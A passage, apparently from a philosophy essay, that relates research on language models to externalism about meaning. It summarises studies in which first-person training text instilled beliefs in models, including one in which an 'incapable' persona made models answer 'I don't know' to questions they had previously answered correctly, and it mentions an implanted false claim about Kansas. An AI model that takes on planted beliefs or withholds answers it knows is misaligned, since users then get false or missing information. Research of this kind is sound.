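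In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about himself. On questions about coping, memory and other matters outside the training, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The belief persisted when the models were given another role. Models trained on the reactions of someone who thinks he is incapable said "I don't know" to questions they had previously got right at three to six times the rate of models trained on the opposite belief.

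These reactions hardly ever stated the belief. A complaint about a late bus, for example, describes the bus, yet the model still came to answer as if it were incapable. Text can therefore change a model's attitudes through what it reveals about its writer, as well as through the facts it describes. It is less clear that the model acquired a belief about itself, because its judgements about other people shifted by similar amounts.

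### What the experiments hold constant

These researchers changed the text and kept the surroundings the same, including Kansas and the temperature at which cakes bake, which is the reverse of the case of the twin models trained before 1750.

| Comparison | Surroundings | Training text | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model before and after it reads the Kansas documents | same | different | different |
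| The twin models on Earth and Twin Earth | different | same | same |

The first comparison shows that the facts a text describes shape a model's internal states, and through them what the model takes to be true. Externalists don't deny this. If Oscar's teachers had told him different things about water, he would have had different beliefs, but they would still have been beliefs about water.

Experiments of this kind cannot confirm or refute the externalist's claim, because it concerns the second comparison, in which the models' internal states and answers are the same. The experiments even depend on an assumption about reference. Slocum and colleagues could call an implanted claim false only because they assumed that the model's word "Kansas" refers to Kansas, where the amendment failed.
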